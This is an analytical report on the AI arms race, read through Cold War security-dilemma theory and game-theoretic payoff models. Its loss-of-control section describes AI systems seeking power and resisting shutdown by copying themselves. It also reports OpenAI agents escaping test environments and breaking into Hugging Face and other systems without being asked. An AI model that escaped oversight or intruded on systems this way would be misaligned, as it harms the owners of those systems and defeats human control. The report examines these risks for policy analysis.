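# Security Dilemmas and the Cold War Analogy in AI Arms Races

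## The AI race and the ideas used to describe it

"AI arms race" commonly refers to the competition among states and companies to develop artificial intelligence faster than their rivals. Writers took the phrase from the naval and nuclear build-ups of the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and it usually comes with the argument that nobody can slow down because a rival will not. Much of the theory behind that argument dates from the Cold War. Its central idea is the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make others less secure, so they respond in kind. In this report, racing means developing AI as fast as possible and accepting more risk in order to stay ahead or catch up.

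In 2026 both Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company that makes the Claude models, and Donald Trump, the US president, made the argument in public. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January, Amodei said he wished AI would arrive more slowly than he expected. But he said slowing down was impossible because "we have geopolitical adversaries building the same technology at a similar pace", and an agreement binding both sides would be very hard to enforce. In September a reporter asked Trump whether the industry should slow down. He replied that the United States was leading China and "frankly, I want to keep it that way because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

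Trump claimed that the prize is so large that the side in front should not want to slow down, even under a treaty that worked perfectly. Amodei's concern was trust, since a mutual slowdown might suit everyone but nobody could police it. By September he had shifted somewhat, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called on the industry to hold back its own progress. However, according to The News International's *Is AI race with China makes safety second priority?* (2026), he thought the United States could slow only to the extent that China would not catch up. David Sacks, co-chairman of a White House advisory council, answered the executives by talking about them instead of China. Superville and Tang quote him as saying that the executives set the pace, so they could simply agree among themselves not to build superintelligence.

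### Three competitions under one name

Trump was talking about a contest between countries and Sacks about one between firms. "AI arms race" covers both, and a third as well.

Of the AI races, the military one is closest to an arms race in the traditional sense. Armed forces want AI for weapons, intelligence and command, and each fears that its rivals' AI will be better. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, worry that automated warfare leaves commanders less time to decide in a crisis. A weaker nuclear power that is losing ground might hand launch decisions to a machine, and they cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. They add that a rival's strength is harder to judge than in earlier arms races, because intelligence services can count planes and missiles but not AI, and tests of what AI can do are imprecise.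 Two governments could therefore look at the same balance of forces and both conclude that they would win a war.

The US-China contest has a different goal, which is to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) or superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues define AGI as AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. An expert council of the World Economic Forum uses a looser definition, which requires only something similar to human cognition across a range of digital settings. Benjamin Larsen, who leads the council's work, said in early 2026 that some systems already met that definition to some extent. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds human ability at almost every intellectual task. People who think it matters enormously who gets there first usually have in mind a feedback loop in which AI takes over part of the research that produces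 better AI, the better AI does that research faster, and a lead of a few months could grow into one that no rival can close.

The AI race has had official backing in Washington since at least 2024, when the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which reports to Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. Anthropic has also published an argument that democracies must lead in developing and deploying AI. Rendall and colleagues, however, judge that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, and they fear that an American push to get there first could provoke China into a race.

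Rivalry between companies is the most visible of the three competitions and the most ordinary. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) describes a handful of firms in "an outright race to win market share and attract investor cash". Amodei concedes that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom on safety. But the leading American companies all answer to one government, which could order them all to slow down at once, whereas no authority stands above both the American and Chinese governments. Amodei made the same distinction at Davos. He said that if the United States stopped selling advanced chips to China, the remaining competition would be "between me and Demis" (Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind), and that he was very confident the two of them could work it out.

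James Lewis, writing for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), would drop the phrase "arms race". He argues that old arms races were easy to measure because anyone could count battleships or bombs. AI, in his view, is a software tool, not a weapon, and dozens of private firms build it for profit, so the best measures of success are revenue and market share. He notes that nobody spoke of an "internet arms race" twenty-five years ago. His argument seems right about the companies but fits the other two competitions less well, because armies buy AI and two governments can frighten each other into rushing a technology that neither would call a weapon.

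What people will accept also depends on which competition they have in mind. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited in The News International, thinks Sam Altman of OpenAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta see the race as mainly economic, whereas Amodei fears what an authoritarian state would do with the technology. The same article notes that the AI industry has for years used the argument from China to resist regulation. This moves from a premise about two states to a conclusion about how a government should treat its own firms. That inference needs separate justification, since some safety rules might reduce a country's lead only slightly or not at all.

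### Loss of control

Arms races have long carried the dangers of being overtaken by a rival and of unintended war. Rendall and colleagues add a new danger, loss of control, in which advanced AI acts outside human direction and nobody can correct it or switch it off.

An AI system could seek power without being conscious or hating people. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they like, but that tells them little about why the system behaves that way. It may have picked up a goal that nobody intended. Whatever the goal, more resources and freedom would help the system achieve it, and being switched off would prevent it. A capable enough system would therefore have reason to resist shutdown, perhaps by copying itself across the internet. Researchers disagree about how likely this is. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even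 chance of power-seeking AI by 2043, and a review from the same year that found no good reason for great confidence either way.

Both predate the events of summer 2026, when OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and, without being asked to, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, lists further intrusions by OpenAI's agents, including into a Medicare statistics portal and a parks app in Australia. The harm was slight, and this was not a full loss of control. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misdirected swarm of agents could take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

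Damage of that kind would not stop at the border of the country that built the swarm. In most contests between states, the winner gains what the loser gives up. But an AI outside all human control would serve neither side, so the state that built it first would gain nothing. Rendall and colleagues write that a state with a decisive lead might place itself at the top of a world hierarchy, but an escaped AI might take that place instead.

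The harm would fall on winner and loser alike, so a state that holds back alone could still be ruined by its rival's mistake. Some people see this as the strongest possible reason for two rivals to stop together, while others conclude that if the rival is going to take the risk anyway, their own state may as well lead.

### How to read a game

Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose, can set out that disagreement. A game has players, the choices open to each, and payoffs, which are numbers for how much each player values each outcome. In the table below, the players are two states, A and B. Each either restrains itself or races, without knowing what the other will do. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's, from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

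| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and 4 by racing, so racing is A's *best response*, the choice that gets a player the most given what the other player does. If B races, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by racing, so racing is again the best response. Racing is therefore a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. B faces the same numbers, so both race and each gets 2.

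That outcome is an *equilibrium*, meaning that neither player gains by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone in it. Here, both players would prefer the 3 they would get by restraining together, but a player that restrains alone drops to 1. A promise to restrain does not help, because each side still does better by breaking it, which is Amodei's point about enforcement. Trump's "whoever wins AI wins" refers to only one of these payoffs, the 4 that goes to a side racing alone.

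These payoffs are assumptions, and they produce the prisoner's dilemma, one of several games that scholars have applied to AI. Suppose both governments came to believe that a state racing alone would probably lose control of what it built, and lowered the value of that outcome from 4 to 2. A would now do better to restrain if B restrains (3 against 2), but would still do better to race if B races (2 against 1). Racing is no longer dominant, and the game has two equilibria, one in which both race and one in which both restrain. Changing this one payoff makes mutual restraint stable, since neither side gains by breaking it alone, but not certain, since each side must still expect the other to restrain.

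### "Do not play"

Restraint is popularly called the "do not play" strategy, which echoes the 1983 film *WarGames*. In the film, a military computer simulates many nuclear wars, finds that none has a winner, and concludes that "the only winning move is not to play". Everyone loses a nuclear war in the film, so neither side has a reason to start one. But in the first version of the game above, a state that declines to play while its rival continues gets the worst possible outcome. Whether the film's advice is good for AI depends on which of these situations the AI race resembles.

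It also depends on what "not playing" means, because people use such terms for very different things. A full halt, in which nobody trains more capable models, is one extreme. Sacks suggested something narrower, refusing only to build superintelligence. Amodei says outright that pacing does not mean halting. Companies would continue training models, but only as fast as safety work can keep up. Parrack means something milder still, running research below its top speed, for instance by capping the computing power it uses, while deploying finished AI as widely as before. A successful argument against a unilateral halt may not apply to a modest slowdown.

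How much a frontrunner can slow down and still stay ahead depends partly on the size of its lead. *America and China*, a Hoover Institution essay by Dan Wang, puts the American lead over China in late 2026 at six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper figure, and Parrack puts the lead in research at a few months. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, puts the performance gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. These figures need not conflict, because the lead in months is the time the follower takes to reach the leader's present level, while the percentage compares the two on the same day. Where all the best models score near the top of a test, half a year's work may make a difference of only a few points. Neither kind of figure shows which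 capabilities the lead is in or how long it will last, which Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks of anyone who talks of leading in AI.

The gap in computing power is wider. Wang puts American capacity at roughly seven times China's and Parrack puts it at about nine times, although a single leading American lab has only some 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack gives the lead in computing power more weight than the lead in models because data centres full of chips are much harder to steal. A rival could wipe out much of a research lead overnight by stealing a finished model or copying the methods behind it, and American labs are not on course to secure themselves against a determined state.

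## The security dilemma and whether AI creates one

American officials may regard a large lead in computing power as insurance. Chinese officials have to consider what else the United States could do with that computing power, since no higher authority can guarantee how it will be used. The political scientist John Herz named this predicament the security dilemma in 1950.

Herz argued in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma* (1950) that when groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack or dominate it. Each therefore gathers power, which alarms the others, and the cycle continues because nobody ever feels entirely safe. This can happen even when nobody wants a war. Herz had in mind a world split between two blocs and newly armed with atomic bombs, but he thought the problem was as old as human society.

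Robert Jervis's *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978) developed the idea into a theory of when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening anyone, but states can rarely protect themselves without threatening others. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but any navy able to do that could also raid a coast, cut off trade or isolate colonies. When Germany built a powerful fleet before the First World War, the British foreign secretary, Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no British naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Grey was right about Berlin, but the British often overlooked that they could seize German colonies and trade in any quarrel, which the Germans knew very well.

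Peaceful intentions do not remove the problem, because a rival cannot see them or count on them to last. Leaders change their minds and cannot bind their successors. A government that knows it is peaceful also tends to assume that everyone else knows it, so it takes a rival's objection to its weapons as proof of the rival's bad intent. Jervis quotes US Secretary of State Dean Acheson, who told a senator in 1949 that any nation that felt threatened by the NATO treaty should remember the biblical line about the guilty fleeing when nobody pursues them.

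In Jervis's view, the strongest driver of the dilemma is the harm a state suffers if it holds back and its rival does not, which was the payoff of 1 in the game described earlier. A state that could survive being cheated can wait and see what its rival does. In the American debate over the hydrogen bomb, opponents of a crash programme thought the United States would still be safe if the Soviet Union got ahead, while supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain in that case. People who expect an AI lead of a few months to become permanent reason as the supporters did, because they think a state could not survive being cheated even once.

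### Spiral or aggressor

Jervis used the term "spiral model" for the process in which two states that want only security drive each other into hostility. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) describes the security dilemma as the model's rational foundation. If the spiral model fits a rivalry, threats make things worse and reassurance helps. The deterrence model describes a rivalry in which one side wants more than security. In that case, restraint, meaning here a decision not to match the rival's build-up, invites attack, and firmness keeps the peace.

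A rival that is arming looks much the same in both models. In the 1930s, British leaders assumed that Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances, partly because of what they believed about the origins of the First World War. Their policy would have suited an insecure Germany, but Jervis writes that it "helped destroy Europe". By January 1939, Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain was reasoning differently. He told Mussolini that no combination of powers could now attack Germany successfully, and asked why Germany wanted more weapons.

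Chamberlain's question is hard to answer for China or the United States today. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) quotes the American National Security Strategy's claim that AI "will decide the future" and a Chinese five-year plan's pledge of "extraordinary measures" to lead the field. Both could be statements of ambition, but if the first state to build superintelligence would gain a permanent advantage, a state that wanted only safety would also have to try to be first. Jervis thought the dilemma was at its most vicious when expansion was the only route to security, because "status-quo powers must then act like aggressors". Neither government's wish to lead therefore settles which model applies. Rendall and colleagues' judgement that China does not yet seem bent on racing to superintelligence is better evidence, and it favours the spiral model.

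A British army memorandum of 1903, which Jervis reprints in a footnote, shows how easily a planner can overlook mutual restraint. It considered whether to build a railway to Seistan, on the border of Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain. If only Russia did, Britain would be much worse off. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money to be no better off. The memorandum concluded in favour of building, and never mentioned that both countries could leave the railways unbuilt. An argument for racing that compares only being first with being second also leaves out the option of neither side racing.

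### Offence, defence and four possible worlds

According to Jervis, the severity of the dilemma depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether anyone can tell preparations for attack from preparations for defense.

Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy a rival's army and take its land than to defend one's own. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, express this as the ratio of the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. The ratio determines whether an arms race dies down. Suppose that one dollar of defence offsets three dollars of attack, and that new forces can do either job. If one side adds $90 million of forces, its rival can restore its safety with $30 million, the first side then needs only $10 million, and the sums soon become trivial.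 If it instead takes three dollars of defence to offset one dollar of attack, the rival needs $270 million to answer the same $90 million, and the first side then needs $810 million.

A separate question is whether striking first brings an advantage. Before 1914, European leaders believed it did, because Bismarck's wars had been quick and cheap. They sought allies in advance, reacted sharply to each other's military budgets and, in the final crisis, hurried to mobilise before the enemy could. They were wrong, because trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Leaders' beliefs about whether attack or defence has the advantage can therefore matter as much as which one actually does. According to AI Frontiers, a similar belief is now spreading that AI favours whoever strikes first, in everything from air raids to cyberattacks.

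*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* argues that a greater advantage for offence is not always worse. In its model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They fare worst at intermediate levels of offensive advantage, where they need expensive forces to deter attack and the wars that still happen are large. When offence has a very strong advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and cheaper. Even in this model, a technology that moved the world away from a strong defensive advantage would at first do harm.

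The other variable is whether defensive weapons can be told apart from offensive ones. If they can, peaceful states can recognise each other, get warning when another state prepares to attack, and agree to ban the weapons that attackers need. A fort cannot be used to invade a neighbour, whereas heavy mobile artillery is most useful for breaking through fortifications. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish diplomat at the disarmament talks between the wars, thought it hopeless to try to separate the two, since a weapon was offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". The British foreign secretary, John Simon, replied that practical people could still see that some things lay well to one side of the line, even if it was difficult to draw finely. Scholars still disagree about how much a state's weapons reveal about its intentions. Blagden (2021), in *When Does Competition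 Become Conflict?*, notes that "offensive realists", who expect states to seek power whenever they can, think it hopeless to try to signal peaceful intent through the choice of weapons.

Putting the two variables together gives Jervis's four worlds.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **Attack and defence look alike** | Doubly dangerous | Security dilemma, but states may be able to make themselves safe together |
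| **Attack and defence look different** | No security dilemma, but aggression is possible; peaceful states can arm differently and get warning | Doubly stable |

Jervis thought most of history belongs in the top right, because fortifications and obstacles usually favour the defender but the armies behind them can also attack. Europe before 1914 was close to the doubly dangerous world in the minds of its leaders, but he argued that what their weapons could actually do put it in the doubly stable one. France and Germany could both have made their frontiers nearly impregnable, and nobody would have had a reason to mobilise first.

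AI belongs in the top row of the table. Meserole (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Security Dilemma*, points out that AI is not a single weapon. Armed forces build it into tanks, aircraft, submarines, command centres and supply systems, and a general model that plans deliveries for a hospital can also plan them for an invasion. Software has no equivalent of the physical clues that Jervis relied on, such as how far a gun can travel. Commercial use makes a military purpose even harder to identify. In the railway age, a line across empty country alarmed the neighbours more if it had no commercial value, because only an army could want it. But companies have good business reasons to build data centres, so a rival that sees a new one cannot tell whether it has a military purpose.

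It is hard to say whether AI favours attackers or defenders, and the answer probably differs from one use to another. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who fear that AI could favour attackers by helping them invent biological weapons. The best evidence so far concerns cyberattack, where AI is already strong and attackers need the same skill as defenders.

### The hard case: finding flaws in software

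Software contains mistakes, and anybody who finds one can either get it fixed or use it to break in. Governments and criminals stockpile *zero days*, which are mistakes that the software's makers and users do not know about.

AI models have become much better at attacking computer networks within a year. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network built by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. AISI found that it succeeded in three of ten attempts. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a much harder network, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, whereas the company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Constantin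 (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and Britain's cyber security agency told organisations to reassess their resilience. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no human defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. The tests show what the models can do as attackers, but little about how attackers would fare against defenders with the same models.

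Defenders want those models too. The UK government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* describes a government team that is testing frontier models for use in protecting public bodies. OpenAI's "Critical" label covers, among other things, models that can find zero days in many well-protected real systems and build working attacks on them without human help. A company could use the ability to find zero days to repair its own software. A foreign government that learns of such a model cannot tell from its abilities alone what the owner will do with it.

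Jervis found the same problem in submarine warfare. A peaceful state could in principle reassure its rival by giving up research on hunting submarines. But it needs that research to protect its own submarines, because the research shows how a rival might find them. A state that stopped looking for software flaws would likewise leave its own hospitals and power stations exposed. What a state does with the flaws it finds reveals more about its intentions than the search does. When two countries run the same software, reporting a flaw to the maker protects both, while keeping it secret leaves both open to attack. However, the rival can see only the flaws that are reported, not those kept secret.

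Whether better tools help attackers or defenders more depends on how good the tools become. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, work this out with a simple model. A system has N undiscovered flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the defender finds D, each at random. A flaw is useful to the attacker only if the defender has missed it, so the expected number of usable zero days is

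A × (N − D) / N

An attacker and a defender might both search a system with ten flaws and get equally better at finding them. If each finds two, the attacker can expect 1.6 usable flaws, because the defender will usually have found different ones. If each finds five, the attacker can expect 2.5. The number falls back to 1.6 if each finds eight, and to zero if each finds all ten. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they also find it in ground invasions. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate its troops on a gap in the defender's line. When both are large enough, the defender has filled every gap, and the invasion fails because attacking prepared troops is harder than holding a position.

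The model assumes that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated and that no new flaws appear in the meantime. Dropping the first assumption helps the defender, because two sides using similar AI tools would tend to find the same flaws. The second assumption is more worrying, because programmers write new software all the time, which brings new flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect a decisive advantage for defence only if defenders can find most flaws faster than new ones arrive. The model also treats a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but in practice somebody has to write a patch and thousands of organisations have to install it.

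The two sides also improve at different times. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trailed the best models in cyber ability by six to ten months in 2025, though AISI later measured a narrower gap. Whoever has the best model first gets a few months to repair software before others can attack it with similar tools, or to break in before others can repair it. A hidden flaw becomes useless once somebody fixes it, so whoever holds it has some reason to use it early. Jervis argues that vulnerable missiles create the same pressure to act early.

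Cyber capability therefore seems to belong permanently in the top row, while its column depends on the stage of development. Garfinkel and Dafoe's model gives reason to hope that it will end up on the defensive side, where states can manage the dilemma. But it may first pass through the doubly dangerous world, and nobody has measured how far along this path the models of late 2026 are.

### Military AI

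Autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, raise the older kind of security dilemma. Meserole separates uncertainty about how a rival will use them from uncertainty about how powerful they will turn out to be. In the 1930s every major power knew roughly what aircraft and mechanised artillery could do, but nobody knew how an army would combine them until Germany overran Poland and France. A planner who cannot rule out another such surprise buys more weapons as insurance, and rival planners see the purchases.

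According to AI Frontiers, leaders are less willing to tolerate a deficit in AI than they were in ships or missiles. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29, yet its fleet fought the Royal Navy to a draw at Jutland in 1916. China deters the United States with about 600 nuclear warheads to the American 3,700. Policymakers seem to believe that a similar shortfall in AI would leave them with no influence at all, and they will act on that belief, as leaders did in 1914, even if it is wrong.

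Faster weapons add to the danger by leaving leaders less time to find out what is happening. Leaders have traditionally had about 15 to 30 minutes to check a report of incoming nuclear missiles and decide on a response. Manoeuvring hypersonic weapons steer around sensors and defences, and could cut that to less than ten minutes. AI Frontiers says these weapons depend on AI-enabled guidance. People under such time pressure tend to seize on the first idea anyone offers. During the Cuban missile crisis, American advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options in the first days, and then had time to decide against them.

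AI Frontiers argues that governments would not respond by letting a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons, because political leaders trust their own judgement too much to give up such an important decision. In its view, this is why the American and Chinese presidents found it easy to promise in 2024 that they would not. Of more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published, none concerned nuclear decisions. The argument is persuasive for a leader who is alive and in contact with the armed forces, but less so for one who fears that a first strike will cut those links. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point notes that Russia has reportedly kept Perimeter, the Soviet "dead hand" system, which passes launch authority down the chain of command if an attack cuts off the leadership. North Korea said in 2022 that it would launch "automatically and immediately"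 if an attack endangered its nuclear command. The essay also raises the possibility that American missile defences could lead rivals to see automation as necessary to their own retaliation. Even a purely defensive system could therefore make the other side's weapons more dangerous to everyone.

Even if only a president can order a nuclear launch, AI may still influence the decision, because the president may be acting on an AI system's report that missiles are on the way. The Modern War Institute essay cites Herbert Lin of Stanford, who observes that governments rarely say whether their promises of human control cover the systems that assess early warnings.

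As Rendall and colleagues point out, nobody can count AI as they count missiles. In 1949 American and British aircraft carrying paper filters picked up radioactive particles from the first Soviet atomic test, yet some senior American officials still refused to believe that their nuclear monopoly was over. According to the Modern War Institute essay, a breakthrough in AI will have no equivalent of these filters, so a government might not know when a rival had crossed an important threshold. Rendall and colleagues note that a state could also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its systems. Misjudgement can make governments too fearful as well as too confident. If they overestimate each other, they build weapons to close gaps that do not exist, as the United States did in the 1950s when it believed the Soviet Union led in bombers and missiles.

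States can reduce some of this ignorance. Meserole recommends that armed forces display new systems publicly, as China's navy did with a fleet of more than 50 drones, and notes that commercial markets reveal a good deal about what AI can do. Cutting trade between the two countries would remove some of that information. But markets reveal only what companies have released. Before its Astra model was on sale, when no customer could have tested it, OpenAI judged that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber ability in the model.

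AI could also make rivals less likely to misjudge each other. Rendall and colleagues, who worry about the opposite, acknowledge that advanced AI could supply better information, help monitor arms agreements and be less prone to the emotions and mental shortcuts that lead people into wars by mistake. The Modern War Institute essay reports a similar hope that AI, properly used, will improve early warning, so that leaders spend less of their short decision time on false alarms. This is plausible, and a state could benefit from better warning even if its rival had none. But better information can also bring back the problem of telling defence from offence, because a system that recognises mobile missile launchers well enough to confirm that they have not moved can also show an attacker where they are.

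AI can produce convincing decoys and false signals as well as see through them. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that the resulting chronic doubt about the nuclear balance could make both sides less tempted to strike first while encouraging them to spy and arm. Both effects are possible because a government needs to be nearly certain that a first strike will work before launching one, but it needs only to suspect that it is behind to buy more weapons.

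## Four games of arms competition and which of them fits AI

A government that fears falling behind might or might not stop buying weapons if it knew that its rival had stopped. That depends on what it wants, and game theorists sort arms competitions by how the players rank the possible outcomes. By convention, the four payoffs in a game of restraint and racing have letters:

- T, for temptation, is the payoff from racing while the rival restrains itself.
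- R, for reward, is the payoff when both restrain themselves.
- P, for punishment, is the payoff when both race.
- S, for sucker, is the payoff from restraint while the rival races.

Restraint here means not building AGI or superintelligence, except where a model defines it differently.

Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, assumes that neither player loves war, so both prefer T and R to P and S. The games differ in the other two comparisons. A player that prefers T to R is tempted to exploit a rival that holds back. A player that prefers P to S is afraid of being exploited and would rather join a race than sit it out. A prisoner's dilemma has both temptation and fear, a stag hunt has only fear, and chicken has only temptation. In harmony, which has neither, restraint is the dominant strategy. Deadlock violates Slantchev's assumption because its players prefer a mutual race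 to mutual restraint.

| Game | Order of payoffs | Equilibria | As an arms competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prisoner's dilemma** | T > R > P > S | Both race | Each side arms whatever the other does, though both would prefer mutual disarmament |
| **Stag hunt** | R > T > P > S | Both restrain, or both race | Each side will disarm if it is sure enough that the other will |
| **Chicken** | T > R > S > P | One races and the other restrains | Each side wants to be ahead, but would rather back down than collide |
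| **Deadlock** | T > P > R > S | Both race | Both sides prefer an arms race to arms control |

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950 at RAND, an American research organisation. In the story behind the name, the police question two suspects separately. Whatever one suspect does, the other gets a lighter sentence by informing. Both therefore inform, and both go to prison for longer than if both had kept quiet.

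The stag hunt comes from Rousseau. In the version in Oye's *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy* (1985), hunters surround a stag, and all will eat well if everyone stays in place. If one leaves to chase a rabbit, the stag escapes and the hunters who stayed go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag to a rabbit, so a hunter would leave only out of fear that another will leave first. Jervis applies the story to arms, where mutual disarmament is the stag and a state that disarms alone is the hunter who goes hungry.

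A state in a prisoner's dilemma builds weapons even when it is sure that its rival has stopped, whereas in a stag hunt, proof that the rival has stopped could end the race. People often give the reasoning of one game as evidence for the other. For example, a 2023 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare presents the Cold War as a prisoner's dilemma, arguing that neither superpower could be sure the other was not building weapons, but that uncertainty is a reason to build weapons in a stag hunt.

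In chicken, two drivers speed towards each other, and the one who swerves loses face. Each does best to swerve if the other drives on and to drive on if the other swerves, so neither has a dominant strategy. Glenn Snyder compared chicken with the prisoner's dilemma as models of international politics in 1971. According to W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory*, analysts usually read nuclear crises as chicken. A driver wins by convincing the other that a crash is likely. Slantchev gives the example of Greenpeace, which planned to send activists in small boats into the path of a ship to make it turn around. Its representative told a radio interviewer that nobody was in danger. Slantchev calls this nonsense, because the captain had no reason to turn unless he thought he might kill someone. In an AI race of this sort, a government might display recklessness to make its rival hold back. But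 chicken is a poor fit for a race that both sides keep up for years, because in chicken either side would do better by dropping out if the other kept going.

Deadlock gets less attention because it poses no puzzle. If the United States and the Soviet Union both preferred an arms race to arms control, Oye writes, conflict was inevitable and it makes no sense to ask why they failed to cooperate. He cites the political scientist Harrison Wagner, who warned that scholars trying to explain a conflict should consider deadlock before they look for a missed common interest. Trump's wish to keep the American lead sounds like deadlock, while Amodei's doubts about enforcement would fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt.

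### How risk changes the game

When outcomes are certain, only the order of the payoffs matters. Slantchev explains that when outcomes depend on chance, the size of the payoffs matters too, because a player risking disaster has to consider how much worse it would be than backing down. An invented example shows how much risk alone can change an AI race.

Suppose that mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 4, being raced against 0, and racing together 1. A catastrophe, such as a loss of control, is worth −10 to both. Let q be the probability of catastrophe if one state races and q′ the probability if both do. The expected payoffs are then

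T = 4(1 − q) − 10q = 4 − 14q

S = 0(1 − q) − 10q = −10q

P = 1(1 − q′) − 10q′ = 1 − 11q′

while R stays at 3, because nobody is racing.

| q | q′ | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 5% | 20% | 3.3 | 3 | −1.2 | −0.5 | Chicken |
| 10% | 15% | 2.6 | 3 | −0.65 | −1 | Stag hunt |
| 10% | 20% | 2.6 | 3 | −1.2 | −1 | Harmony (restraint is dominant) |

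The prize for winning and the penalty for losing are the same in every row. Temptation disappears when T falls below 3, which happens once q exceeds 1/14, or about 7 percent. Fear disappears when a state facing a racing rival would only make things worse by joining in. With q at 10 percent, that happens once q′ exceeds about 18 percent. If a second racer added no danger, so that q′ equalled q, fear would never disappear, because a state would still gain something by joining in.

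In the chicken row, each government wants to be the only one that races, but neither knows which will give way. Slantchev's lecture analyzes such cases using *mixed strategies*, in which each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Here each state would race with probability 30 percent, so both would race 9 percent of the time and exactly one 42 percent of the time. Governments do not choose at random, but the probabilities can represent how unsure each is about the other. One of Slantchev's results is counterintuitive. If B's payoff from racing alone rises from 3.3 to 3.6, A races 46 percent of the time instead of 30. With the higher payoff, B would always race unless A became more likely to race too, so the equilibrium requires A to race more often. A higher payoff for one side therefore makes it more likely that both will race, even if neither makes a mistake.

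The stag hunt row has two equilibria, so a state's choice depends on the probability r that it assigns to its rival holding back. Restraint has an expected payoff of 3r − 1(1 − r), and racing has one of 2.6r − 0.65(1 − r). Restraint is therefore better when r exceeds 0.35/0.75, or about 47 percent. A state that had no idea what its rival would do, and so set r at one half, would narrowly prefer to hold back. Slantchev is more pessimistic about stag hunts in general and expects fear to prevent cooperation in most cases. His view would fit better if a second racer added no risk and q′ were also 10 percent, because a state would then need to be 69 percent confident in its rival's restraint before it held back.

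Risk can also end a deadlock. A frontrunner that was sure of winning might value a race between both states at 3.5 instead of 1, and would refuse a treaty that offered it 3. It would accept that treaty if it put q′ above about 4 percent.

These thresholds depend on how bad a catastrophe is compared with what a state gains by winning. Measured from mutual restraint, a state that races alone stands to gain 1 and risks losing 13, and 1/(1 + 13) is the 7 percent above. More generally, temptation disappears once the risk exceeds

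gain / (gain + loss)

If catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, it takes a 50 percent risk of catastrophe to cancel the expected gain from racing. If catastrophe is nine times as bad, 10 percent is enough, and if it is ninety-nine times as bad, 1 percent is enough. This arithmetic is the basis for the claim that the AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma, at least for anyone who takes human extinction seriously and puts its probability in the range that some heads of AI companies have given. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also looks for such thresholds, for a moratorium on superintelligence. The weak point is that people disagree about the size of the gain. A leader who expected superintelligence to cure ageing in time might put an enormous value on having it soon, and would accept a much higher risk.

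The formula does not include how bad it would be to lose, although the usual argument for racing is mostly about that. Losing does not affect the comparison between T and R, because the rival is holding back in both cases. How bad losing would be affects how much a state must trust its rival before holding back itself. If being raced against were worth −5 instead of 0 in the stag hunt row, the game would still be a stag hunt, but a state would need to be 92 percent sure that its rival would hold back, rather than 47 percent. The claim that losing would be disastrous for America is therefore a reason to demand very good verification. Showing that America should race even if China has verifiably stopped would take a separate argument.

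### A slowdown in place of a halt

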